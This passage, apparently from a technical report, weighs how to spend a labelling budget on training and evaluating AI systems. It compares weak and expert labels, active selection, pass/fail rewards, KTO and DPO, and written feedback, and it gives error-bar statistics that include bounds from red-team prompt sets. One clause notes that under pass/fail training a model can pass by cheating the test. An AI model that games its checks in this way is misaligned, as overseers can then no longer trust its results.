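| $257 | 0.9 | 77% | 1,220 weak, 135 correct |
| $1,025 | 0.3 | 82% | 420 weak, 980 correct |
| $4,097 | None | 87% | 4,097 correct |

The shares are percentages of labels, so they can be misleading about spending. With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels are weak, but they account for only about half the spending. With $1,025, three in ten are weak, and they account for about 4%.

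Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes:

- Quantity-dominant: the developer can't afford enough labels of either kind for the model to learn all it can from them. Every dollar should go on weak labels.
- Mixed: there is enough money for the model to learn nearly everything the weak labels can teach, but not enough to do the same with correct labels. The best plan is to buy many weak labels and spend the rest on correct ones.
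- Quality-dominant: the developer can afford enough correct labels to train the model fully, and weak labels add nothing.

Counting bits would not have predicted this result, because a weak labeller tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake, and buying more of its labels doesn't average those out. In one of the tests, the weak labels were right 70.2% of the time. If yes and no are equally common and the errors fall equally on both, each weak label carries 0.12 bits. That is 1.2 bits per dollar, compared with 1 bit per dollar for a correct label, so by this measure a developer should buy weak labels at every budget.

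Mallen and Belrose also found that putting two examples with weak labels in the prompt during training raised accuracy from 70% to 75% with a $65 budget, and from 82% to 84% with a $1,025 budget. The quality of the labels on those two examples hardly mattered.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but 256 brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten correct labels, the minimum OpenAI's training service would accept, so weak labels were not worth buying at any budget tested. Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's service may differ from their own training in other ways. If the trend holds, a developer with a much larger model should favour a few careful labels, at least for tasks the model can already do.

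The clinic shouldn't copy the dollar thresholds, because the experiments used tasks that are common in the text language models learn from and didn't test whether a model could become more than 99% reliable. The clinic can run its own small version by training one model on trainees' verdicts, one on specialists' verdicts and one on a mixture, all at the same total cost, then comparing the models on cases with a known diagnosis.

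### Active selection for language models

Results from 2026 disagree about how much active selection saves when the labels are comparisons between a language model's answers.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) claims the largest saving. A nine-billion-parameter model trained on fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched what ordinary RLHF achieved with 200,000. For each request, the model wrote 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to the same reward model each predicted which answer in every pair a person would choose, and the method requested a human judgement on the pair where their predictions varied most. For a request to classify a comment's sentiment, for example, the method favoured comparing "positive" with "neutral" and ranked "Positive" against "Positive sentiment" last.

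Better questions account for only part of the tenfold saving. The ordinary method collected all its comparisons on answers from the original model, while the new one kept collecting them on answers from the latest version. Asghari and colleagues credit both changes with large gains, but the tenfold figure is for the two together. The experiment also involved no people. A reward model trained on human choices picked between the answers and also judged the results. It picked by the Bradley–Terry formula, which the model in training also assumed, and real people's choices may fit that formula less closely.

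Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction in the comparisons needed, from a billion to a million. They extended fitted curves far beyond the 200,000 comparisons they had, so this forecast is not a sound basis for a developer's budget.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of selecting which answers to compare. Both methods used the latest model's answers, but one chose pairs at random, while the other chose requests where the answers varied most, then pairs with the largest predicted gap in quality. Selection did not consistently increase how often AI judges preferred the trained model, and it made each round take about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs, some training runs damaged that model badly and its average score on general tests fell by 10 to 12 points, whereas with selected pairs the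 score barely changed.

These experiments used models of at most seven billion parameters and a single selection rule, which differs from the one Asghari and colleagues used. When a pair has a large predicted gap, the winner is predictable, so developers learn little from the reply about what people want, but the pair may still be a useful training example. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) also favour large gaps. They report results as good as or better than those of methods that don't adapt their choices as replies come in, with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that many existing rules come from classical experimental design and don't suit comparisons.

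A developer with a limited budget is safer collecting comparisons on the current model's answers. A rule for selecting which comparisons to label is worth adding if it beats random selection in a pilot with the same number of labels.

### The cost of waiting between rounds

Every method that learns from one set of replies before choosing the next has to wait for each set to come back. Asghari and colleagues updated their model after every 64 comparisons, so 20,000 comparisons took more than 300 rounds. Their simulated person replied immediately, but if the clinic's specialists needed a day for each round, the same schedule would take most of a year.

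Even a single pause in labelling can bring too little benefit to justify the delay. Mallen and Belrose spent the money for correct labels on the examples the model was least sure of after its weak training, so the careful labellers couldn't begin until that first stage had finished. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257, a difference within the variation between runs, and made no difference at $1,025.

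Using fewer, larger rounds of questions may lose very little. Hu, Lipton and colleagues normally updated their network after every 30,000 questions. When they updated it after every 3,000 instead, accuracy rose for some selection rules and fell for others, and their two best rules needed more questions to label the whole dataset.

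## Training language models on pass/fail signals or written feedback

Each pass/fail verdict covers a whole output, however the developer selects the outputs to judge. This matters more for a language model than for an image classifier, because a language model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it reaches an answer. A pass/fail reward, a training signal that shows only whether the whole attempt succeeded, doesn't identify which of those words helped. The developer could instead give the model a correct answer to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) or use written comments on what went wrong.

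### The case against pass/fail rewards

Suppose a model has probability p of producing the correct answer to a question. Showing it that answer provides −log2 p bits of information. Telling it whether its own attempt was right or wrong provides H(p) bits on average, where H is the binary entropy function.

| Chance that the model is right | Bits from the correct answer | Average bits from a verdict | Attempts per pass |
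|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 | 1.1 |

The second and third columns measure different things, so the last row does not show that a verdict carries more information than a full label. The second column gives the information in one particular answer, which the model already expected, while the third is an average over passes and fails. A fair comparison averages over every answer that could turn out to be correct. In the earlier example where half of the clinic's patients have an infection, a full label carries 1.75 bits on average. If the system guesses each cause as often as it occurs, a verdict on its guess carries 0.84 bits. When there is one right answer, a verdict cannot carry more information than the answer itself, because anyone who knows the answer can mark the attempt.

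The gap grows when the model reasons at length. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so it can learn from every token. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that each token provides at most 16 bits of information at the start of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it. He estimates that reasoning models were writing more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so a pass/fail reward gave them less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens per task, the rate would fall to less than 1 bit per million tokens.

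These rates are per unit of computing, not per hour of human time. Checking answers with software takes no human time. When a specialist checks them, the clinic pays for the time she spends reading the case and the explanation, regardless of how many reasoning tokens the model generated first.

A low pass rate is a problem under either budget. Developers often train on pass/fail rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works like this:

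1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem.
2. Software gives each attempt a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail.
3. The developer subtracts the group's average from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If one of four attempts passes, it gets a score of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. With 16 attempts per problem, the chance that all fail is 98% at a pass rate of 0.1%, 19% at a pass rate of 10%, and close to zero at 50%.

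*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) compared training on correct demonstrations with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. It used 1,877 invented problems in which a model has to diagnose why an AI training run failed. Software marked the answers and gave partial credit. Before either kind of training, the model scored 0.311 out of 1 on the hard problems. Training on 1,200 demonstrations raised the score to 0.785, while fifteen steps of GRPO from the same starting point raised it only to 0.314. Fifteen steps is a very short run, so this doesn't rule out GRPO working with more training.

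Sagtani and Garg then ran 60 steps of GRPO to see what it could add to supervised fine-tuning. The score rose by 0.22 points on familiar kinds of problem, which could be chance, and by 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. They found that most of the remaining errors were the same in every attempt, which probably left GRPO little to compare. Partial credit can't solve this problem, because identical attempts get the same score.

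### Why a few bits can be enough

People's verdicts may only need to convey what they want, if the model can work out how to do it some other way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons, which carried at most about 900 bits in total. The robot learned the movements by practising in the simulator, where a reward model fitted to the comparisons scored its attempts.

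A pretrained language model starts with much more ability than that robot did. It may already solve the problem some of the time, in which case training on the verdicts only has to make it succeed more often.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) uses the number of bits in pass/fail verdicts to predict how many of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) need to be trained. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so the verdicts carried about 320,000 bits, at one bit per attempt. The smallest ordinary LoRA add-on for that model has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information. As the researchers expected, training the add-on alone worked as well as training the whole model.

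That result is consistent with each attempt supplying one bit, but it isn't a strict test of that. At 16 bits per parameter, the add-on could hold 48 million bits, which would have been enough even if each attempt had supplied 100 bits.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, on school maths problems with pass/fail rewards, but changed only 13 numbers. The trained model solved 91% of the test problems. Those 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training used three rounds of four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, which makes 90,000 verdicts, so the model needed to retain only a tiny part of the information the verdicts could have carried. Training the same number of parameters on written solutions instead produced a score of 83%.

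It is less clear how much the 13 parameters added. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text but 88.2% in a table, and the higher figure would mean a gain of less than four points. The same table has better evidence from six maths tests, where the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. That would explain why so small a change was enough, but it also means the finding may not apply when a model lacks the knowledge. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tests were in maths. Researchers at the investment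 firm Bridgewater (2026) report that training a very small add-on directly on pass/fail rewards often gives poor results, so they first train a teacher model with no limit on its size, then train the add-on to match it token by token.

When pretraining doesn't help, the pessimistic count seems to hold. In the blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, the author trained models to memorise an arbitrary number between 1 and N. In theory, a model that sees the number needs about the same amount of training examples whatever N is, while a model that learns only whether its guess was right needs more as N grows. The author reports that 60 small training runs matched this prediction. The task closely resembles the guessing game behind the factor of K for classifiers, where nothing the learner already knows improves its next guess.

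### What a count of bits leaves out

A verdict on a model's own attempt can correct a habit that no written solution addresses, because a written solution shows only what its author would do. For example, if the clinic's system already reads scans well but overlooks antibody tests, a specialist's sample explanation may still be mostly about scans.

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, rather than on pass/fail rewards, and then tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. With DPO, which learned from a fixed set of summaries, an AI judge preferred the model's summary to one written by a person 90% of the time on Reddit posts but only 58% on news. With GRPO, which learned from the model's own current summaries as scored by a reward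 model, the rates were 63% on Reddit posts and 59% on news.

GRPO's performance dropped much less than the other method's between Reddit posts and news, which Karouzos and colleagues credit to training on the model's own outputs. But the two methods did equally well on news, and GRPO's drop was smaller because it had done much worse on Reddit posts. The smaller drop is therefore weak evidence for a developer who wants good results on new material.

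Some bits are also more useful than others, as Ord points out. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty internet comment seldom is. Demonstrations have this problem to a lesser degree. A model that imitates a specialist's explanation also learns her turns of phrase, because nothing indicates which words matter. Morris and colleagues argue that pass/fail rewards avoid this because, over many attempts at the same problem, whatever the successful ones have in common becomes more likely and irrelevant differences cancel out.

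Ord is more worried about breadth. Pretraining covers every subject people write about, so models picked up abilities that nobody had planned. He suspects that models trained mostly on pass/fail rewards will improve on the tasks developers choose and much less on anything else. The maths results can't test this hypothesis. He also notes that developers could get more than one bit from an attempt by scoring partial success, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits that way. Developers can also ask for verdicts on single reasoning steps.

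### Learning from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down

Chatbot users sometimes click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. DPO can't use these clicks because it needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that can use them. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point.

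For each output, KTO measures how much more likely training has made it:

r = ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

It then assigns the output a value between 0 and 1:

value after a thumbs-up = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r − z))

value after a thumbs-down = 1 / (1 + e^−β(z − r))

Training raises the total value, so outputs with a thumbs-up become more likely and outputs with a thumbs-down less likely. The reference point z is an estimate of the average r across the model's own outputs. If the model made outputs in general more likely, z would rise too and cancel the gain, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the approved ones. The setting β controls how soon the value levels off, and Ethayarajh and colleagues usually set it to 0.1.

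If an explanation is 200 tokens long and training has made each token 5% more likely, r is 9.8. With z at 0, the explanation's value has risen from 0.5 to 0.73 if it was rated thumbs-up, or fallen to 0.27 if it was rated thumbs-down.

The curve flattens at both ends, so an output has little influence once training has made it much more or much less likely. That helps when somebody has clicked the wrong button, but it can also keep KTO from learning correct verdicts that are difficult. When one kind of click is rare, developers can give it more weight. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs-down.

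The table compares KTO with DPO in their experiments and two later ones. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) tests both methods on the same computer programs, and software determined which programs passed. The figures for summaries show how often an AI judge preferred the model's summary to a human one, and those for the chatbot show how often an AI judge preferred its answer to a reference answer.

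| Test | Origin of the labels | DPO | KTO | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | AI comparisons | 40.0% | 53.5% | Ethayarajh and colleagues |
| School maths, KTO given one output from each pair | AI comparisons | 40.0% | 50.0% | Ethayarajh and colleagues |
| Chatbot answers | Human comparisons | 60.0% | 65.2% | Ethayarajh and colleagues |
| Chatbot answers, KTO given one output per request | Human comparisons | 60.0% | 63.1% | Ethayarajh and colleagues |
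| HumanEval, a set of programming problems | Software tests | 81.7% | 82.3% | *Function-Level Execution Feedback* |
| LiveCodeBench, a harder set | Software tests | 14.2% | 13.8% | *Function-Level Execution Feedback* |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Human comparisons | 89.9% | 81.1% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Summaries of news, after training on Reddit posts | Human comparisons | 58.1% | 51.1% | Karouzos and colleagues |
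| Safe answers on violence, after training on cybercrime | Safety comparisons | 58.1% | 76.5% | Karouzos and colleagues |

Neither method is consistently better. The differences in the chatbot results are within the margin of error, and the two methods score almost the same on programming. KTO's large lead in school maths came from models trained on general comparisons, not on maths problems.

Hardly any of the labels were originally thumbs-up or thumbs-down judgements, because Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly made them from existing comparisons, labelling the preferred output good and the other bad. This turns each comparison into two training examples without adding information, and it loses the record of which outputs were compared. KTO therefore did as well or better with slightly less information, which suggests that how a method uses its labels can matter more than how much information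 they contain.

The loser of a comparison may be a good answer and the winner a bad one, so labels converted from comparisons may differ from those real users would give. The experiments support KTO as a way to train on single verdicts, but they don't show that a thumbs-up from an ordinary user is worth as much as a label taken from a careful comparison.

### Turning written comments into a training signal

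A written comment such as "It leaves out the positive antibody test" gives more information than a thumbs-down, but the formulas above have no term for text. A developer can instead turn the comment into a better output for the model to imitate, use it to revise the model's instructions, or show it to a second copy of the model that acts as a teacher.

Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, converted comments into better outputs. They had noticed that people talking to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot made by Meta, rated only 5% to 6% of its messages, and thought people might complain more readily in the conversation itself. They took some 39,000 chatbot replies that paid workers had already marked good or bad, with a comment on each bad one. To imitate a product with few clicks, they hid 80% of the marks and the workers' corrections but kept all the comments.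 Then they followed these steps:

1. Train a classifier to tell good replies from bad ones, using the 7,768 replies that still had marks.
2. Use the classifier to mark the others.
3. Train a corrector to turn a bad reply and its comment into a better reply. It learned from 1,376 corrections written by workers, and from conversations where the chatbot had recovered by itself.
4. Generate 60 new versions of each bad reply and keep the one that the classifier rates highest.
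5. Train the chatbot on the good replies and on the corrected ones where the comment seemed usable.

Workers then talked to the resulting chatbots and rated their replies.

| Training | Replies rated good |
|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 33.2% |
| Workers' corrections only | 39.4% |
| All five steps | 41.9% |
| All five steps, plus training to avoid bad replies | 45.5% |

The best result with all the hidden marks and corrections restored was 47.0%, so the method recovered most of the improvement the clicks would have added. The method used few clicks, but workers had still written roughly 19,000 comments because about half of the replies were bad.

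The rewritten replies also explain only a small part of the improvement. Shi and colleagues scored each chatbot out of 100 on how closely the words in its replies matched a person's. On new topics, adding the rewritten replies raised the score from 17.9 to 18.5. Training to avoid bad replies, which needs only good/bad labels, raised the share of replies that workers rated good by 3.6 percentage points. Training the chatbot to imitate the comments lowered its matching score from 15.3 to 13.7, below the original chatbot's.

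Comments were most useful for identifying bad replies. When the classifier could see the person's next message, its accuracy rose from about 75% to 95%. But a comment followed every bad reply in the data, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. On real conversations, where people didn't have to explain themselves, the next message raised accuracy only from 57% to 60%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

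Revising the prompt doesn't require training. A language model reads a batch of comments and proposes a change to the prompt, such as "check every antibody result before settling on an infection". The clinic runs the old and new prompts on the same cases, keeps the better one, and repeats this with new comments. One comment can then improve the handling of every later patient. But the clinic needs new verdicts to compare the prompts, and a new prompt can't give the model an ability it lacks.

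The teacher method uses two copies of the same model. The student writes an explanation without seeing the comment. The teacher gets the same patient record plus the comment, and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at each point in the student's explanation. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For example, the student might give the word "antibody" a 1% chance at some point where the teacher gives it 60%, and this difference indicates where the test belongs, which a verdict on the whole explanation could not do.

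The teacher provides a signal at every token, but by the data-processing inequality, its probabilities can't contain more of what the specialist knows about the patient than her one-sentence comment and the record do. The rest of the signal comes from the model's earlier training, so if the model can't interpret the comment, the teacher adds nothing.

### Feedback from AI systems and software

The first method needs no human labour if an AI system writes the better output. Karouzos and colleagues used a larger model to summarise news articles and trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the summaries. An AI judge preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones 83% of the time, compared with 55% when the model was trained on news summaries written by people. Training on a tenth of the data gave almost exactly the same result. Further training on good/bad labels with KTO left the figure at 83%,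 while further training with DPO lowered it to 79%.

These figures probably overstate the quality of the trained model's summaries, because one AI system was judging a model that had learned to write like another. About 10% of the trained model's summaries used the larger model's stock phrasing ("The article discusses..."), compared with 0.2% of those written by people, and the judge's preferences didn't reflect this repetition. The experiment shows that a small number of complete examples can teach a style quickly, but it provides weaker evidence about whether people would find the summaries better.

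Software can supply written feedback too. A failed test may come with a message such as "expected 5, got 4", which a model can read before it tries again. Software can produce a message for every attempt at almost no cost. The usefulness of these messages is weak evidence for the usefulness of specialists' comments, which take time to write and may be vague, mistaken or about something other than the main fault.

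The same caution applies to pass/fail rewards. The maths and programming experiments above relied on automatic checks. If a specialist spent five minutes on each verdict instead, the 90,000 verdicts behind the 13-parameter result would take 7,500 hours. A developer would then collect fewer verdicts, train a reward model on them and use it to score the remaining attempts, as Christiano and colleagues did for the backflip.

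### When each signal is worth its price

If software can check the answers, the developer can start by having the model attempt each problem 16 times. If some attempts pass and others fail, the model can learn from the results through pass/fail training, which takes no human time, although a model can also pass by cheating the test. If every attempt fails, people's time is better spent writing a solution. If every attempt passes, neither signal adds much.

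If people have to do the checking, they can obtain a correct output either by writing one or by judging the model's attempts until one passes. The second route takes 1/p verdicts on average, so it is cheaper when

p > time for one verdict / time to write a solution

If a specialist needs 5 minutes to check an explanation and 20 to write one, getting a usable explanation by checking takes as long as writing one if 25% pass. This threshold is lower if the developer trains with KTO, which can also use the failed attempts, and higher if the specialist makes mistakes in checking. If 25 of 100 explanations are correct, a specialist who errs 10% of the time would approve 30, and a quarter of those would be wrong.

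Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that users give unprompted are worth keeping for training because they cost nothing to collect. When the clinic has to pay for each reply, the mixed results for KTO and DPO give it no general reason to favour either single verdicts or comparisons. It can ask whichever question its specialists answer faster and more reliably.

A comment takes the least extra time when the specialist has already done the reading. If she needs 10 minutes to reach a verdict and two more to explain it, she can give 600 plain verdicts in 100 hours, or 500 with comments. The comments are worth having 100 fewer verdicts if the same fault turns up in many cases and somebody can act on it, even if only by changing the prompt. If the clinic just wants to count how often the system is right, the extra verdicts are more useful.

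## Estimating how often an AI system is right from yes/no answers

To count how often its system is right, the clinic can draw cases at random, ask a specialist for a yes/no verdict on each and report the share of "yes" replies. Another random sample would give a slightly different share. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. For a system with accuracy A and n verdicts, it is

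√(A(1 − A) / n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error beside every score, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors either side. If the specialists approve 80 of 100 diagnoses, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the interval runs from 72% to 88%. With 400 verdicts and the same approval rate, the interval narrows to 76% to 84%, so halving the standard error takes four times as many verdicts.

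The interval accounts only for sampling error. If specialists misjudge 10% of good diagnoses and 10% of bad ones, a system that is right 80% of the time will seem right 74% of the time, however many verdicts the clinic collects.

The clinic also has to decide whether it wants the accuracy on these 1,000 records or on similar patients in future. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of guidance from the US standards agency, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The formula above gives the error for future patients. It overstates the error for the 1,000 records alone, because the clinic has already checked some of them. After 100 verdicts, the error for those records is about 5% smaller than the formula gives, and after 1,000 it is zero.

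Related cases make the standard error larger. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong. Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points once he allowed for this, compared with 0.44 under the simple formula. Similarly, if a clinic asks five questions about each of 40 records, the 200 verdicts are not independent.

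For the same reason, judging one answer for each of 200 patients is better than judging two for each of 100. In an example from Miller, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, a second answer to every question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, while doubling the number of questions cuts it by half.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose system A gets 80% of 400 cases right and system B gets 84% of a different 400. The standard error of the gap is 2.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1.3 to +9.3 points, so B could be the worse system.

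If both systems diagnosed the same 400 patients, the clinic can ignore every case on which both were right or both wrong. Suppose only B was right on 7% of the cases and only A on 3%. The standard error of the gap is then

√((0.07 + 0.03 − 0.04²) / 400) = 1.6 points

and the interval runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points, which favours B. Miller calls this reduction in error "free", since it requires no more questions. Without it, small gaps are hard to establish. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, warns that a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

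### Rare failures

A system that passes every test has a standard error of zero by the formula above, which is plainly wrong. The clinic can instead ask how high the failure rate could be without making a clean run implausible. A system that fails with probability p gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a system fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 such trials, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the 1% claim would then need about 475 trials.

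*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to eight public sets of 250 to 2,100 test prompts. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, but a model that gave one harmful answer per thousand prompts would still have a 59% chance of giving none on this set.

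The same run can be strong evidence about one failure rate and very weak evidence about another. After 520 answers with no failures, the odds that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of almost 14, while the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Showing an improvement takes even more trials. Kaur calculates that developers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version halved the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

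These numbers are for independent trials, but test authors often write many prompts from one template. With 25 variants of each template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts give only about as much information as 150 independent ones. Kaur treats this calculation as a rough adjustment.

The bound also applies only to the kind of case the clinic sampled. If all 300 patients were adults, finding no failures sets no limit on the failure rate for children. Even within the sampled population, a developer may want to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing method estimates this probability by dividing the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 12 types each appeared once in 3,000 tests, the estimate is 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026)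 develops an upper bound on this probability that stays valid however often developers recalculate it during testing.

### When specialists can only rule options out

So far the specialist has known whether the diagnosis was right. A cardiologist may know only whether the illness is heart disease. Yin and colleagues show how to estimate accuracy from such replies when there is a fixed list of K options:

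1. Put one specialist in charge of each option.
2. For each case, pick one of the K specialists at random, whatever the system answered, and ask whether the case is theirs.
3. Record a "yes" as a full label and a "no" as a complementary label.
4. Among the "no" cases, find q, the share in which the system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out.

The share q is higher than the accuracy, because a wrong answer usually avoids the ruled-out option too. The correction takes three steps. If the system is right, it never chose the ruled-out option. If it is wrong, it chose one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to have ruled out any of them, so the two match with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

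1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With the clinic's four causes, A = 3q − 2. If the system avoided the ruled-out cause in 280 of 300 cases, q is 93.3% and the estimated accuracy, A, is 80%.

The random choice in step 2 is essential. If specialists could choose which cause to rule out, they would probably pick the least plausible one. The system would almost never give that cause, so the estimate would be close to 100% whatever the system's real accuracy.

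The estimate is noisier than one from full labels. As a share of n cases, q has variance q(1 − q)/n, and multiplying q by K − 1 multiplies its variance by (K − 1)². Since (K − 1)q = A + K − 2 and (K − 1)(1 − q) = 1 − A, the variance of the estimated accuracy is

(K − 1)² q(1 − q) / n = (A + K − 2)(1 − A) / n

For the 300 cases above, the standard error is 4.3 points, compared with 2.3 points for 300 full labels. The estimate depends entirely on the 20 cases in which the system chose the ruled-out cause, and each of them lowers it by one point.

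With full labels the variance is A(1 − A)/n. Dividing one variance by the other gives the number of complementary labels that match one full label:

1 + (K − 2)/A

This is 3.5 for four options and a system that is right 80% of the time, and 71 for 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time. Small samples can then give impossible estimates. With 16 options, a system that avoided the ruled-out option in 93% of cases would have an estimated accuracy of −5%.

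### Counting the occasional "yes"

Those exchange rates leave out the "yes" replies, which are full labels. The clinic picks the specialist at random, so one question in K gets a "yes". We can measure the value of an average question with Fisher information, which here is one divided by the variance of an estimate made from a single reply. Fisher information adds up across independent replies.

- A full label has information 1 / (A(1 − A)).
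- A complementary label has information 1 / ((A + K − 2)(1 − A)).
- A random question gives the first with probability 1/K and the second with probability (K − 1)/K.

As a fraction of a full label, a random question is therefore worth

1/K + ((K − 1)/K) × A/(A + K − 2)

For four options and 80% accuracy, one yes/no question gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.286 = 0.46 times as much information as a full label, so about 2.2 questions match one full label. For 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes about 13 questions, and most of the information comes from the one reply in 16 that is a "yes".

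To use both "yes" and "no" replies, the clinic has to combine two estimates. Suppose it asks 400 random questions and gets 100 "yes" and 300 "no" replies. The system was right in 76 of the "yes" cases, and it avoided the ruled-out cause in 281 of the "no" cases. The "yes" replies, which are full labels, give an estimated accuracy of 76% with a standard error of 4.3 points. The "no" replies, which are complementary labels, give 81% with a standard error of 4.2 points.

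Yin and colleagues offer two ways to combine the estimates. One is an average that weights each estimate in proportion to one divided by its variance. Here the weights are nearly equal, and the result is 78.5% with a standard error of 3.0 points. The other is maximum likelihood, which finds the accuracy that would make all 400 results most probable, and it gives 78.3%.

The two methods give nearly the same estimate in large samples. The weighted average is easier to calculate, but it can be very inaccurate when there are few full labels. If the clinic had only five full labels and the system was right on all of them, the estimated variance from those labels would be zero, so they would get all the weight. Maximum likelihood doesn't have this problem.

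### Tests on questions, financial reports and medical abstracts

Yin and colleagues tested the formulas on multiple-choice questions with known answers, using small language models from OpenAI. The table shows the average estimate from three runs, with the average within-run standard error in parentheses. The last column uses a weighted average to combine the full labels with K − 1 times as many complementary labels.

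| Questions | Options | Accuracy on the whole set | 300 full labels | 300 complementary labels | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% (2.4) | 77.0% (8.0) | 78.0% (1.8) |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% (1.5) | 92.7% (2.7) | 91.9% (1.1) |
| GPQA (graduate science, 120 of each label) | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2% (4.4) | 59.2% (9.4) | 65.1% (3.3) |
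| MATH | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6% (2.9) | 48.4% (7.7) | 44.9% (2.4) |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 5 | 83.9% | 84.9% (2.1) | 80.4% (5.0) | 83.9% (1.6) |

Estimates from the complementary labels were close on average, but a single run could be far off, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points across the three runs on MMLU-Pro. Combining both kinds of label gave the smallest errors, as expected, since it used the most labels. The combined estimate was still off by 5.6 points on GPQA, mostly because the estimate from full labels alone was 4.7 points too high.

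Yin and colleagues then used documents whose categories resemble fields of expertise. The system had to assign each Japanese financial report to one of 16 industries and each medical abstract to a type of disease. The table shows estimated accuracy, again with the standard error within a run.

| Documents | Full labels | Complementary labels | Weighted average | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
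| 496 financial reports | 19.4% (7.1) | 10.8% (16.5) | 18.0% (6.5) | 17.9% (6.3) |
| 3,269 financial reports | 21.7% (2.9) | 26.6% (5.9) | 22.6% (2.6) | 22.6% (2.3) |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (1.1) | 69.7% (0.7) | 69.7% (0.7) |

Across the three runs, the weighted averages had standard deviations of 4.9, 2.3 and 0.6 points, in the order of the rows.

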